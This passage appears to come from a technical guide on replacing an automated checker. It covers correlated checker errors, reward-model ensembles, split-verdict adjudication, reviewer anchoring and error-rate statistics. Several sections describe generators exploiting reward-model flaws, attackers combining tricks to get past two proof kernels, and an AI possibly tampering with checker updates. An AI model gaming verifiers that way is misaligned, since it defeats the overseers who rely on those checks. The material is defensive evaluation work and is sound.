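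The 60% figure doesn't translate directly into an error rate for checkers. Two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong can still choose different answers, but two checkers that are both wrong about an item always agree, because there are only two possible verdicts. The relevant figure is how often both checkers are wrong about the same item, as in the study of nine judges described earlier. The trend matters more than the 60% figure because replacing both checkers with stronger models could lower each one's error rate while making the remaining errors more alike.

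Researchers have tried a version of the both-must-accept rule in reinforcement learning, where a reward model scores a generator's answers. A generator trained on one reward model learns to exploit that model's flaws. One remedy is to score each answer with several reward models and use the lowest score. The lowest score is above a threshold only if every score is, so this is equivalent to requiring every reward model to accept the answer.

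Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with reward models that differed in their random starting points. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. When they used a single reward model's score to pick the best of many answers, quality as measured by the larger model eventually fell as the score rose. Using the lowest score from the group instead almost eliminated this decline.

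Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion the same year in *Helping or Herding?* Groups whose members had separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, did better than groups whose members differed only in the final stage. But neither kind eliminated the problem, because all the members made some of the same mistakes and the generator's answers shifted towards those mistakes. *WARM*, by Ramé and colleagues (2024), instead averages the internal weights of several reward models to make one, which takes no more compute to run than a single model. The averaging works only if the models share their pretraining, so it gives up the kind of diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

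### Does an attacker have to beat both at once?

The rule forces an attacker to beat both checkers at once, which is the usual argument for it. How much harder this makes the attack depends on how the attacker searches.

Take a generator that isn't looking for flaws and simply produces bad items like those in the example. Each one is another chance for an accident:

| Rule | False-accept rate | Bad items until one passes, on average | Chance that at least one of 100 passes |
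|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent alone | 1% | 100 | 63% |
| Both must accept | 0.67% | 150 | 49% |
| Both must accept, if mistakes were independent | 0.03% | 3,333 | 3% |

Because the two checkers' mistakes overlap, adding the second makes an accidental false accept only a third less likely per item. If their mistakes were independent, it would make one about 33 times rarer. Two proof kernels probably do much better on honest proofs, because each makes very few accidental false accepts and a bug in one is often absent from the other.

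A generator that searches for flaws can do better than chance. Suppose one trick in a thousand gets past the first checker, a different one in a thousand gets past the second, and one item can contain both. If the generator receives only the combined verdict, it has to find both tricks at once, which takes about a million attempts on average. If it receives each checker's verdict, it can find the tricks one at a time in about 2,000 attempts, because the attempts needed for each trick are added instead of multiplied. The July proof combined two flaws in this way, one for each kernel.

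Teams that control access to their checkers can therefore gain some security by revealing only the combined verdict, but Lean's kernels are public, so anyone can run each one separately. If one of the checkers is out of date, an attacker can learn its flaw from the published fix instead of searching for it.

An attacker who needs a separate trick for each checker has plenty of room for both in a long proof, a program or an essay, but little in a short numerical answer. The tricks also have to be compatible, since something that fools one checker may cause the other to reject. This gives the defender an advantage that grows with the differences between the checkers. If the checkers share a flaw, however, the defender loses this advantage because a single trick can fool both.

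### Choosing a second checker

A team can ask in advance what the two checkers have in common:

- For code, find out what each checker's developers copied or ported, and which parsers, exporters and libraries both use. A different programming language is weak evidence of independence, as lean4lean showed.
- For data, check whether both rely on the same answer key, or whether the developers trained one on verdicts from the other. A wrong key makes both wrong on the same items, and a model trained on the incumbent's verdicts will tend to copy its mistakes.
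- For language models, prefer different families with separate pretraining. Two versions of one model, or one model with two prompts, should count as close to a single checker until measurements show otherwise.
- For method, look for a checker that relies on different evidence. Running a program on test cases and asking a model to read the code can fail for different reasons, whereas two models reading the same code have more in common.
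- For the specification, have someone outside both projects check that it captures what the team wants. Two checkers can follow a wrong specification perfectly.

These questions help the team choose candidates, but only a measurement shows how often the chosen pair accepts the same bad items. The test has to use bad items, because agreement on good ones doesn't show how often both checkers wrongly accept. In the running example, both checkers would accept about seven of 1,000 randomly chosen bad items, compared with 0.3 if their mistakes were independent. Two or more would be a warning, because independent mistakes would produce that many less than 4% of the time. Zero would not prove that the pair is safe against an attacker, who doesn't choose items at random.

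Keeping both checkers current conflicts with the advice to freeze versions during a shadow run, but a security fix should take priority over the freeze. The team can install it, start a new count, and rerun everything the old versions accepted. Rechecking proofs is quick, as the arena's times for Lean's main library show. One commenter on Hacker News warned that daily updates carry another risk, because an AI system could try to tamper with the checker's distribution instead of looking for a bug in the checker. The team should therefore confirm that each update comes from the checker's developers before relying on its verdicts.

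## Settling split verdicts with tests and human reviewers

Two checkers that make different mistakes also disagree more often, and a team has to find out which one is right about each split item. That takes evidence independent of both, and the cheapest steps come first:

1. Reproduce the split by running both checkers again on the saved item.
2. Find the exact claim on which the verdicts differ.
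3. Run a test that decides the claim, if there is one.
4. Ask people, if no such test exists or its result is unclear.

The first step is to rerun the checkers to identify splits caused by noise. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which judges whether an AI agent has completed a task on a website. Its agreement with human labels varied noticeably between runs with identical prompts, because the language model wrote a different grading rubric each time. If a split disappears on a rerun, the team should log the checker as unstable on that item and still look for the correct verdict. Rerunning until the checkers agree would give a bad item several chances to pass.

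The second step is to ask a question about the item rather than ask which checker is right. In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, an agent reported that a model improved image captioning by 6.2% on a standard score, but the abstract on the agent's screen gave 2.8%. If one checker accepted this answer because the agent had found the right page and another rejected it, the disputed claim would be a single number that anyone could look up in seconds.

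Sometimes the checkers measure different things. Rosset and colleagues grade an agent's process separately from the outcome. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login page earns full marks for process but fails on outcome, because the user still doesn't have the product. A checker that grades process and one that grades outcomes would disagree on this item even if neither made a mistake.

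The right test depends on the item. A team can run a program on test cases, recompute an answer by a different method, or inspect the file or shopping cart that an agent was supposed to change. If the same dispute keeps coming up, it may be worth building a test for it. Camargo gives an example from climate science, where simulations can't be compared bit for bit across compilers. Scientists built a statistical test of whether a run represents the same climate, so that a senior colleague doesn't have to judge 400 simulated years by eye.

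### How VeriHarness picks a check

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) automates the second and third steps for office work such as reports and spreadsheets. A language model attempts a task ten times and then compares the results. Where they differ, a component called the disagreement resolver looks for evidence in the source files. The resolver settles disputes between candidate answers, but a team replacing a checker can use the same method to settle disputes between verdicts.

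In a simplified example, a task asks for a company's revenue according to its final financial report. Two of three attempts give 100 million and cite a draft, while the third gives 120 million and cites the final version. A majority vote would choose 100 million, but the resolver checks the version history, finds that the final report replaced the draft, and chooses 120 million. Majority votes are often wrong in practice too. On one benchmark, 74% of disputed claims had a correct answer among the ten attempts, but the most common answer was correct for only 47%.

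The resolver prefers the check with the largest expected information gain, which is

*H*(before) − expected *H*(after).

*H* is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, calculated as −Σ *p* log₂ *p* over the possible answers. A new-only accept from the 10,000-item example has a 26% chance of being bad, so its entropy is 0.83 bits. A test that is always right would remove all of this uncertainty. If 90% of good items and 20% of bad ones pass a test, it would remove 0.32 bits on average. A test that good and bad items pass equally often would remove none. For example, checking that the revenue figure is positive wouldn't help, because 100 million and 120 million are both positive. In VeriHarness, the model estimates the gain roughly instead of calculating it.

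After each check, the resolver discards any candidates the evidence contradicts. If none remain, it records a new answer only if the evidence establishes one. The final record marks any claim the evidence doesn't settle as unsettled. A team needs to be just as careful with imperfect tests. A new-only accept that passes the 90%/20% test still has a 7% chance of being bad, which is high enough to justify a review at the prices used earlier.

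VeriHarness also includes written guidance on which evidence should decide a dispute. For code changes, it lists, in order, what the program does when executed, the wording of the task, the conventions of the codebase and the project's own tests. Agreeing on such an order in advance makes it harder for engineers to pick whichever evidence favors the checker they prefer.

With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 49.6 for a single attempt to 54.3 when the system used only the resolver. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it rose from 47.2 to 51.5. These scores measure the quality of the work after revision, so they don't show how often the resolver settled disputes correctly.

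A resolver also never examines points on which every attempt agrees, and Zhang and colleagues found that 34% of those points were wrong on the benchmark mentioned above. A second component challenges them. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result, but the mistake came in a later step. Recomputing the same quantity in the same way can therefore give false reassurance, so a team's review queue should include some items on which its checkers agree.

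### Reviewing without seeing the verdicts

When no test settles the claim, people should judge the item before they see either checker's verdict. If the queue contains only items that the new checker alone accepted, reviewers will soon come to expect good items, even if the verdicts are hidden. Mixing in items with known answers and items on which the checkers agreed makes that expectation a less useful guide. The items with known answers also show how often the reviewers are wrong.

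Two reviewers should work separately, with a third to settle disagreements. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of items and they disagree on 18%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, both are wrong more often. Two reviews cost 4 at the earlier prices, slightly more than the 3.70 lost on average by rejecting a new-only accept without review. A team on a tight budget can reserve double review for items where a false reject is expensive, plus a random sample to measure how often reviewers disagree.

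Reviewers also need a "cannot tell" option, or they will guess. One annotator in Rosset and colleagues' study gave an agent credit for a list of UPS locations and services because the services sounded normal for UPS. On a second look, the annotator realized that no screenshot showed those services. A form that asks for the evidence behind each verdict, such as a screenshot or a line of code, would make such gaps easier to notice.

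### What happened when reviewers saw the verdict

Rosset and colleagues measured how human judgements changed once people saw the verdict of a checker, the Universal Verifier. Annotators managed by the firm Browserbase reviewed records of an agent's work on 106 web tasks, with at least two people per task. They first judged each record without seeing the checker's verdict, then saw its verdict and scores and said whether they agreed. The table gives the results for whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

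| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Kappa between two annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Kappa between the combined human label and the verifier | 0.39 | 0.63 |

Kappa corrects agreement for chance. Two reviewers who each accept 80% of items at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) without reading anything. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

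κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this study, raw agreement between annotators rose slightly while kappa fell. The figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 53% to 63%, because annotators called far fewer tasks successful after seeing the verdict, and people who reject most items agree more often by chance. Raw agreement changed by three tasks out of 103, too few to show that seeing the verdict made annotators more or less consistent with each other.

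It also can't show whether the verdict anchored them, pulling their judgements towards it regardless of the evidence, because two people who both defer to a verifier agree as well as two who both find the truth. Their changes of mind are more informative. Annotators changed 34 of their judgements, or 16.6%. Of these changes, 33 brought them into line with the verifier, and 31 were from success to failure. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would a verifier that detects faults people miss. At least some of the changes were corrections. In one task, the agent found the list of Brooklyn maps the user wanted but never gave it to the user, and an annotator noticed this only after reading the verifier's reasons.

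The study can't separate the two explanations, because the same people judged the same items in a fixed order, and Rosset and colleagues describe no control group that took a second look without the verdict. The first stage wasn't fully independent of the verifier either, since annotators worked from a rubric the verifier had written. To measure anchoring, a team could randomly assign some reviewers to take a second look unaided, and show others a deliberately wrong verdict on items with known answers to see whether they defer to it.

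The order of the stages affects one of the study's main conclusions, that the verifier agrees with humans about as well as humans agree with each other. For the Browserbase tasks, this conclusion depends on a kappa of 0.58 between the verifier and labels that annotators gave after seeing its verdict. With the blind labels, kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between annotators. Blind labels are therefore the safer basis for measuring a checker. Showing reviewers both checkers' reasons afterwards, without identifying the checkers, can still help them reach the right verdict on an item, so a team should record the labels from both stages.

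### Using a third model as judge

A third language model is a cheaper way to settle the splits than a human reviewer, but it works only if its mistakes have little to do with those of either checker. Suppose a third model judges the 540 new-only accepts in the running example and accepts 95% of the 400 good ones, or 380. If its mistakes are unrelated to the new checker's, it might also accept 3% of the 140 bad ones, or about 4. If it comes from the same family as the new checker and repeats half of the new checker's mistakes, it accepts 70 bad ones. The team would then conclude that the new checker was right about 450 of the 540 items, or 83%, when the true figure is 74%, and using a copy of the new checker as the third model would raise the estimate to 100%.

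A judge from the new checker's family therefore brings back the circularity of treating the new checker's verdicts as correct. A majority vote among the two checkers and the judge doesn't help, since the new checker's family would have two of the three votes. A judge from the generator's family is also best avoided, because Goel and colleagues found that judges favor models similar to themselves.

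A team can test whether a judge is independent enough of the new checker by giving it items that tests or people have already found to be bad. If the judge accepts the items that fooled the new checker much more often than other bad items, it shares the new checker's weaknesses. A more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge. Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an older web-task checker from WebVoyager. On their in-house data, the checker's false-accept rate fell from 45% to 10%, but its false-reject rate rose from 24% to 44%.

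A model related to the new checker can still collect evidence, because anyone can check a quotation against the source file or rerun a calculation. VeriHarness uses the same model to do the work and to check it, and much of its advantage comes from looking things up in the source files. The remaining risk is that the model doesn't look in the right place.

### When nobody has defined the rule

Some splits have no correct verdict because the rule is incomplete. *Explicitly Defining and Modifying Ed25519 Validation Rules* (de Valence, 2020) explains that programs can follow the published standard for Ed25519, the signature scheme in Camargo's example, and still disagree about whether a signature is valid. Such disagreement is unacceptable in the cryptocurrency Zcash, because all the computers on its network have to agree on which transactions are valid.

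Zcash's original software took its rule for validating Ed25519 signatures from version 1.0.15 of the libsodium library. A bug in the library made this rule differ from Zcash's own specification, and the developers later changed the specification to match. A later libsodium release changed the rule again, so Zcash had to stay on the old version for a time. The developers of Zebra, a second Zcash program, tried to copy the old behavior exactly but at first copied the wrong build configuration. Tor Project's *Potential consensus divergence from Ed25519 edge cases* describes 196 test cases created during this work, on which other implementations gave widely differing results.

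One source of disagreement is that the standard allows two equations. The stricter one is

*SB* = *R* + *kA*,

where *B*, *R* and *A* are points on a curve and *S* and *k* are whole numbers. The more permissive one multiplies both sides by eight first. Some points on the curve become zero when multiplied by eight, so if the two sides differ by one of these points, the signature fails the first equation and passes the second. Recomputing can't show which verdict is right, because both calculations are correct.

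De Valence's proposal, ZIP 215, settled the matter by requiring the permissive equation. Every signature already on the Zcash blockchain stays valid, and programs can check signatures in batches, which the old rule didn't allow. The new rule lets users create weak keys, but de Valence argues that those users would harm only themselves. Camargo presents ZIP 215 as a rule that no longer refers to the incumbent, though one argument for it was compatibility with signatures the incumbent had accepted.

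Other projects have chosen differently. The developers of Oasis, another blockchain, wrote down a rule that keeps a property called strong binding, which helps prevent signers from disowning what they signed. They have considered switching to ZIP 215 for compatibility with other projects, but would have to give up strong binding. Someone has to be responsible for a decision like this, and reviewers shouldn't make it again for each item. Once the rule is written, the team should correct any checker that doesn't follow it and rerun the items whose earlier split verdicts depended on the rule.

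### Recording the cause of each split

A short set of cause codes helps a team act on what it learns:

| Cause | When to use it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent wrong | Evidence contradicts the incumbent's verdict | Record the error and keep the item as a test |
| New checker wrong | Evidence contradicts the new checker's verdict | Do the same, and search for similar items |
| Rule unclear | The facts are settled but the rule doesn't determine the verdict | Have the rule's owner decide, then rerun both checkers |
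| Bad input | The answer key is wrong, or part of the item is missing | Repair the item, rerun both checkers and count it against neither |
| Undecidable | The necessary evidence doesn't exist or costs too much | Apply the default verdict and count it separately |

Details of the fault can go in a separate field. Rosset and colleagues sort agents' failures into 24 types, such as an incorrect calculation or an unrequested purchase. With 600 split verdicts, each type would have an average of 25, too few to learn much about most types.

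The first sample case uses a real task from the study with invented verdicts. A user wants the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that meets several conditions. The incumbent rejects the agent's choice and the new checker accepts it, and both repeat their verdicts on a rerun. The new checker's reasons include that the agent set the right filters and sorted by price. The incumbent's reasons don't contradict this, so there is no need to inspect the filters again. The checkers disagree about whether a cheaper car qualifies. A saved screenshot of the filtered results shows one, so the incumbent is right and the cause is "new checker wrong". The team then searches for other cases that only the new checker accepted and in which the user asked for the cheapest or largest of something.

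In the second case, a user asks an agent to book a restaurant through Resy, and the agent books the right table through OpenTable without mentioning the change. The old checker accepts the result and the new one rejects it. The confirmation page proves only that the booking exists, which is not in dispute. Two reviewers who haven't seen the verdicts also split. One accepts because the user has a table, and the other rejects because the user asked for Resy.

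Rosset and colleagues' guidelines support both views. For judging the outcome, Rosset and colleagues assume that most users are flexible about the booking site, but they also list silently switching sources as an agent error. The cause of the split is therefore "rule unclear". The team has to decide whether a named website is a requirement, because asking more reviewers would only show which reading is more popular.

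### When the queue overflows

At the example's rate of 6%, a system that handles a million items a day would produce 60,000 splits a day. If a reviewer can settle 100 a day, the team would need 600 reviewers. Grouping splits by the disputed claim reduces the load, since one corrected answer key or written rule may settle hundreds of them. The rest need a default verdict, which the team should choose before the queue fills up.

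When false accepts are very harmful, a team should reject unreviewed items by default. Suppose reviewers have time for only 200 of the 540 items that only the new verifier accepts, chosen at random. Rejecting the other 340 loses about 252 good items, while accepting them lets through about 88 bad ones. Using the earlier figures for each type of error, the total loss is about 1,260 for rejecting them and 8,800 for accepting them. Rejection is also easier to reverse, because a reviewer can reconsider the item later, whereas a team can't withdraw a weapons recipe from someone who has already read it.

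The case for rejecting unreviewed items by default is stronger when someone may attack the system. If unreviewed items pass by default, an attacker can submit thousands of confusing items to fill the review queue and then get a bad one accepted. If unreviewed items are rejected by default, the same attack delays good work, which is harmful, but the team will notice. Accepting by default can be better where a false accept does little damage, as with practice exercises for students.

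Cases that only the old checker accepts need a separate decision. A team with existing users may prefer to keep accepting them until someone can review them.

Whatever the default, the log should mark these items as unreviewed. If the team records them as bad, the new checker will appear to have made hundreds of false accepts that nobody has confirmed. Reviewers should also spend part of their time on a random sample of the whole queue, because findings from only the most urgent or easiest items won't describe the rest.

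## Estimating error rates from settled disagreements

Once reviewers have settled the split items, a team can calculate how many more bad items the new checker accepted than the old one did. It can't yet calculate either checker's error rate, because that also depends on the items both checkers got wrong.

### Why shared mistakes cancel

Each of the new checker's false accepts is either a bad new-only accept or a bad item that both checkers accept. The incumbent's false accepts are the bad old-only accepts plus the same shared items. Write *u* for the number of bad new-only accepts, *v* for the bad old-only accepts and *s* for the bad items that both accept. The difference between the checkers is then

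(*u* + *s*) − (*v* + *s*) = *u* − *v*.

In the 10,000-item example, this is 140 − 20 = 120, which matches the 180 − 60 from the full table. Nobody had to review the 9,400 items on which the checkers agreed. The same subtraction works for good items, so the new checker accepts 400 − 40 = 360 more of them.

The settled splits are therefore enough to calculate the earlier trade-off of one extra bad item for every three extra good ones. Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997) derive a confidence interval for this kind of ratio in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*. They warn that the ratio applies only to the population sampled, because it changes with the mix of good and bad items.

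The settled splits don't show how permissive either checker is. If the checkers share no false accepts, the new one makes seven times as many as the incumbent, 140 against 20. If they share 40, it makes three times as many. If they share 1,000, it makes only 12% more, 1,140 against 1,020. The FDA guidance describes the same limit for medical tests, where settling the disagreements shows which test is right more often but not the relative size of the gap.

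The shared items don't cancel in every popular score. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, study F1, which combines recall with the share of accepted items that are good. In their example, one classifier accepts three items that the other rejects, and only one of the three is good. Both classifiers accept three more items and reject the remaining four, and four of the ten items are good. If the other three good items are among the shared rejections, the more permissive classifier has an F1 of 0.20 and the other has 0. If they are among the shared acceptances, the more permissive classifier has the lower F1, 0.80 against 0.86. A team that reports F1 may therefore have to review some agreed items to learn which checker scores higher. In the 10,000-item example it wouldn't have to, because the new checker would have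 the higher F1 whichever of the agreed items were good.

In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) uses the cancellation result to build a procedure for replacing a deployed model. The deployed model and its candidate replacement run on the same traffic, and people label only a sample of the disagreements. In replayed tests where disagreements were common enough to need labels, the procedure used a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled items regardless of agreement. If the models disagree rarely enough, the procedure needs no labels, because the difference in their error rates can't exceed the share of items on which they disagree.

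The savings are plausible, but the choice of error measure matters more for a checker. A procedure that counts all errors equally would correctly find no regression in the example, because the new checker makes fewer errors in total. A team worried about permissiveness should count only false accepts, or weight them more heavily.

### McNemar's test

A difference of 120 could in principle be luck. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, compares the two kinds of split. If both checkers are equally likely to accept a bad item, a bad split item should fall in either direction with equal probability, like a coin flip. The test statistic is

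(*u* − *v*)² / (*u* + *v*) = 120² / 160 = 90.

If the checkers were equally permissive, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, and a value of 90 would almost never occur by chance.

The test can also compare overall accuracy. The new checker is right on 420 of the 600 splits and the incumbent on 180, so the test statistic is 240² / 600 = 96. The new checker is therefore significantly more accurate and more permissive. A report that it is "significantly better by McNemar's test" could be true and still omit the most important result, that it is more permissive.

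With few splits, the test can miss a large difference. Suppose reviewers find seven bad new-only accepts and one bad old-only accept, the same ratio as in the example. Eight coin flips come out at least that uneven 7% of the time. The result is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level, but it doesn't show that the two checkers are equally strict.

### Reviewing a sample of the splits

Reviewing all 600 splits may take too much work. Suppose the team reviews all 60 old-only accepts and finds 20 bad, then reviews a random 100 of the 540 new-only accepts and finds 26 bad. The team estimates that about 140 of the new-only accepts are bad (0.26 × 540), so the new verifier again has about 120 more false accepts than the old one.

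The standard error of a share *q* estimated from *n* random items is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), here √(0.26 × 0.74/100) = 4.4 percentage points, or about 24 of the 540 items. The old-only accepts add no sampling error because the team reviewed all of them. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 74 to 167 extra false accepts. This is slightly too wide because the sample covers almost a fifth of the 540 items, and correcting for that narrows the interval to 78 to 162. Both intervals describe these 10,000 items, and a fresh batch would vary a little more.

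Putting the raw counts of 26 and 20 into McNemar's test would be a mistake, because the team reviewed every old-only accept but fewer than one in five new-only accepts, so each of the 26 represents 5.4 items. With the raw counts, the statistic would be 6² / 46 = 0.8, which suggests no difference.

Sampling different kinds of item separately can make the estimate more precise. In the earlier example, only the new verifier accepted 540 items. Of these, 300 differed from the answer key only in their units, and 3 of those were bad. The other 240 included 137 bad items. Reviewing 30 items from the first group and 70 from the second, instead of 100 drawn from all 540, would reduce the margin of error on the number of bad items from about 46 to 30.

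The team should also fix the number of reviews in advance. If it checks the interval after every ten reviews and stops as soon as the result looks good, it will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Balachandran avoids this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to be correct all at once with the stated probability. The team can stop at any point, but each interval is wider than an ordinary one for the same number of reviews.

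### What it means to find nothing

If none of the 100 sampled new-only accepts is bad, the standard-error formula gives zero, as if the team were certain that all 540 were good. A better method is to find the largest share of bad items that could plausibly have produced a clean sample.

If a share *p* of the items is bad, the chance that *n* random items are all good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

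(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of the 100 sampled new-only accepts is bad, then by the rule of three up to about 3% of all new-only accepts could be bad, or 16 of the 540. Since 20 old-only accepts are already confirmed bad, that would be good evidence that the new checker makes fewer false accepts than the old one.

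A 3% bound would still be poor evidence that a large system is safe. At the example's rates, a service that handles a million items a day would have 54,000 new-only accepts a day, and up to 1,620 of them could be bad. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 reviews with no bad items. If it finds one, the bound for the same sample size rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

### Sampling the items on which the checkers agree

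To estimate each checker's false-accept rate, the team also has to review some of the items that both accept. In the example, 40 of these 3,440 items (1.2%) are bad. A random sample of 300 would contain three or four bad items on average, but about 3% of such samples would contain none.

Suppose the sample contains three. The team then estimates that 1% of the agreed accepts, or 34 items, are bad, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 100. Adding the settled splits gives the following totals:

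| | Incumbent | New checker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits alone | 20 | 140 | Unknown |
| With 7 shared false accepts | 27 | 147 | 5.4 |
| With 34 shared false accepts | 54 | 174 | 3.2 |
| With 100 shared false accepts | 120 | 240 | 2.0 |

The difference stays at 120 in every row, while the incumbent's total varies more than fourfold. So it makes sense to review the splits first if the team only wants to compare the checkers, and to review more of the agreed accepts if it has promised users a maximum error rate.

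Calculating a false-accept rate also requires the total number of bad items, most of which are among the 5,960 that both checkers reject. If 8 of 300 sampled shared rejections are good, the team estimates about 5,800 bad items there and about 6,000 altogether. The false-accept rates are then 0.9% and 2.9%, close to the true 1% and 3%. This last sample matters more for recall, because without it the team can't estimate how many good items both checkers reject, which is 160 here. Chock and colleagues point out that the ratio of the two false-accept rates doesn't require this sample, since the total number of bad items is the same for both checkers and cancels.

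Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out the estimates and standard errors for this design. The reviewer divides the items into four groups by their pair of verdicts, checks a random sample from each group, and multiplies the share found good or bad by the group's size. In the paper's invented example with 3,000 patients, 800 definitive tests estimated a new test's sensitivity as precisely as about 1,450 definitive tests on patients chosen without regard to the first two results. The method doesn't assume that the two original tests make independent mistakes.

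### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Agreed items can still be wrong, so it is risky to count them as correct without checking them. Laboratories that evaluate medical tests call this shortcut discrepant analysis. They run a new test and an older one on every patient, settle the disagreements with a third test, and count the agreed results as correct.

In the 10,000-item example, treating shared verdicts as correct mislabels as good the 40 bad items that both checkers accept, and as bad the 160 good items that both reject. The estimated number of bad items is then 20 + 140 + 5,960 = 6,120. The incumbent accepts 20 of these, the new checker accepts 140, and both reject the remaining 5,960.

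| | Incumbent's false-accept rate | New checker's false-accept rate | Incumbent's recall | New checker's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1% | 3% | 86% | 95% |
| Agreement treated as truth | 0.3% | 2.3% | 90% | 99% |
| Incumbent treated as truth | 0% | 8.3% | 100% | 98% |

Treating agreement as truth makes both checkers look better on both measures, because it forgives every mistake they share.

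The argument about this method started with DNA tests for chlamydia. In *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, Green, Black and Johnson (1998) describe discrepant analysis as a way to evaluate a new test that may detect infections the older one misses. Hadgu (1996) had already objected, in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, that its estimates are too high even if the third test is perfect. Lipman and Astles (1998) also found, in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, that the bias usually makes the new test look better than it is.

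According to Hadgu's *Discrepant analysis* (1999), defenders of the method replied that its estimates of specificity were typically less biased than those based on the older method, bacterial culture. (Specificity is one minus the false-accept rate, if accepting an item corresponds to a positive test.) Hadgu disputed this claim too. In 2000, McAdam's *Discrepant Analysis* used a hypothetical example to show how much the method could inflate a test's results, and Hadgu endorsed the conclusion in an editorial, *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*.

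The table supports part of each side's case. For the new checker's false-accept rate, discrepant analysis gives 2.3%, much closer to the true 3% than the 8.3% from treating the incumbent as correct. For its recall, discrepant analysis is slightly further from the truth. Hawkins and colleagues found more generally that either method can be the more biased one. A team replacing a checker can avoid both methods by reviewing a few hundred items on which the two checkers agreed.

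The FDA rejects the method partly because it can only raise apparent agreement. Its 2003 draft guidance gives an example in which two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients. After a third test settles the nine disagreements, apparent agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. The new test's apparent sensitivity is 45 out of 46, or 98%, although it detects only 44 of the 51 infected patients, or 86%. Settling the disagreements by flipping a coin would also raise apparent agreement.

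Researchers still estimate error rates by resolving only the disagreements between two tests. *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting*, a 2021 study of chlamydia testing in Fiji, treated the result that two of three tests agreed on as correct, and ran the third test only when the first two disagreed. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* (2022) reports a sensitivity of 100% for chlamydia in urine after resolving 11 disagreements. Neither procedure can find an infection that both original tests missed.

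*DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbots, includes a similar step. Human annotators reviewed only the cases where they had disagreed with a language-model judge, after seeing the judge's label and reasons. Agreement between the human majority and the judge rose from 0.79 to 0.97. The paper rightly warns readers not to treat the second figure as an independent measure of agreement.

### When reviewers make mistakes

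The calculations so far assume that adjudication is always right. Suppose instead that reviewers misjudge 10% of good items and 10% of bad ones. They would call 126 + 40 = 166 of the new-only accepts bad, and 18 + 4 = 22 of the old-only accepts. The estimated difference would be 144 instead of 120. The mistakes don't cancel because the new-only accepts include far more good items for reviewers to mistake for bad ones.

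If the team knows the reviewers' error rates, it can correct for them. Let *a* be the share of bad items that reviewers pass, *b* the share of good items that they fail, and *f* the share of a group that they call bad. The true share of bad items in the group, *q*, satisfies

*f* = *q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*b*,

so

*q* = (*f* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

For the new-only accepts, *f* is 166/540, or 30.7%, and the formula gives (0.307 − 0.1)/0.8 = 26%, which is correct. Dividing by 0.8 increases sampling error by 25%. If the reviewer's error rates were 40%, the division would multiply sampling error by five.

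Reviewer error has the largest effect on the agreed accepts, where bad items are rare. In a sample of 300 with three or four bad items, reviewers who wrongly fail 10% of good ones would fail about 33 items in total. Nine in ten of those failures would be mistakes, so a second reviewer should examine each one. Reviewers can also miss bad items, which raises the upper bound for samples with no findings. If they miss 20% of bad items, the rule of three becomes 3/(0.8*n*), and zero findings among 100 items gives an upper bound of 20 bad items among the 540 instead of 16.

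### Estimating without any correct verdicts

Statisticians have also tried to estimate error rates from the checkers' verdicts alone. A latent-class model treats the correct verdict as a hidden variable and estimates the error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement. With two checkers, the model has five unknowns: each checker's false-accept rate and recall, and the share of good items. The shadow run gives four totals, but they must add up to 10,000, so only three are independent. Many combinations of error rates therefore fit the totals perfectly.

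In 1980, Hui and Walter solved this by adding a second group of items with a different share of good ones. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the data provide six numbers to estimate six unknowns. A third checker would also provide enough numbers. *The estimation of sensitivity and specificity in colorectal cancer screening methods* applies a latent-class model to three screening tests, because people who test negative often receive no follow-up that would reveal a missed cancer.

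These solutions assume that the checkers' mistakes are independent given the correct verdict, which Hawkins and colleagues call "a highly questionable assumption in most cases". The running example violates this assumption. Suppose the team has a second large batch with a different mix of good and bad items and the same error rates. The two-group model then estimates false-accept rates of 0.3% and 2.3% and recalls of 90% and 99%, almost exactly the figures from discrepant analysis. Independent checkers with such low error rates would hardly ever accept the same bad item, so the model treats nearly every jointly accepted item as good. The model fits the data perfectly, so the team couldn't detect the problem from the totals.

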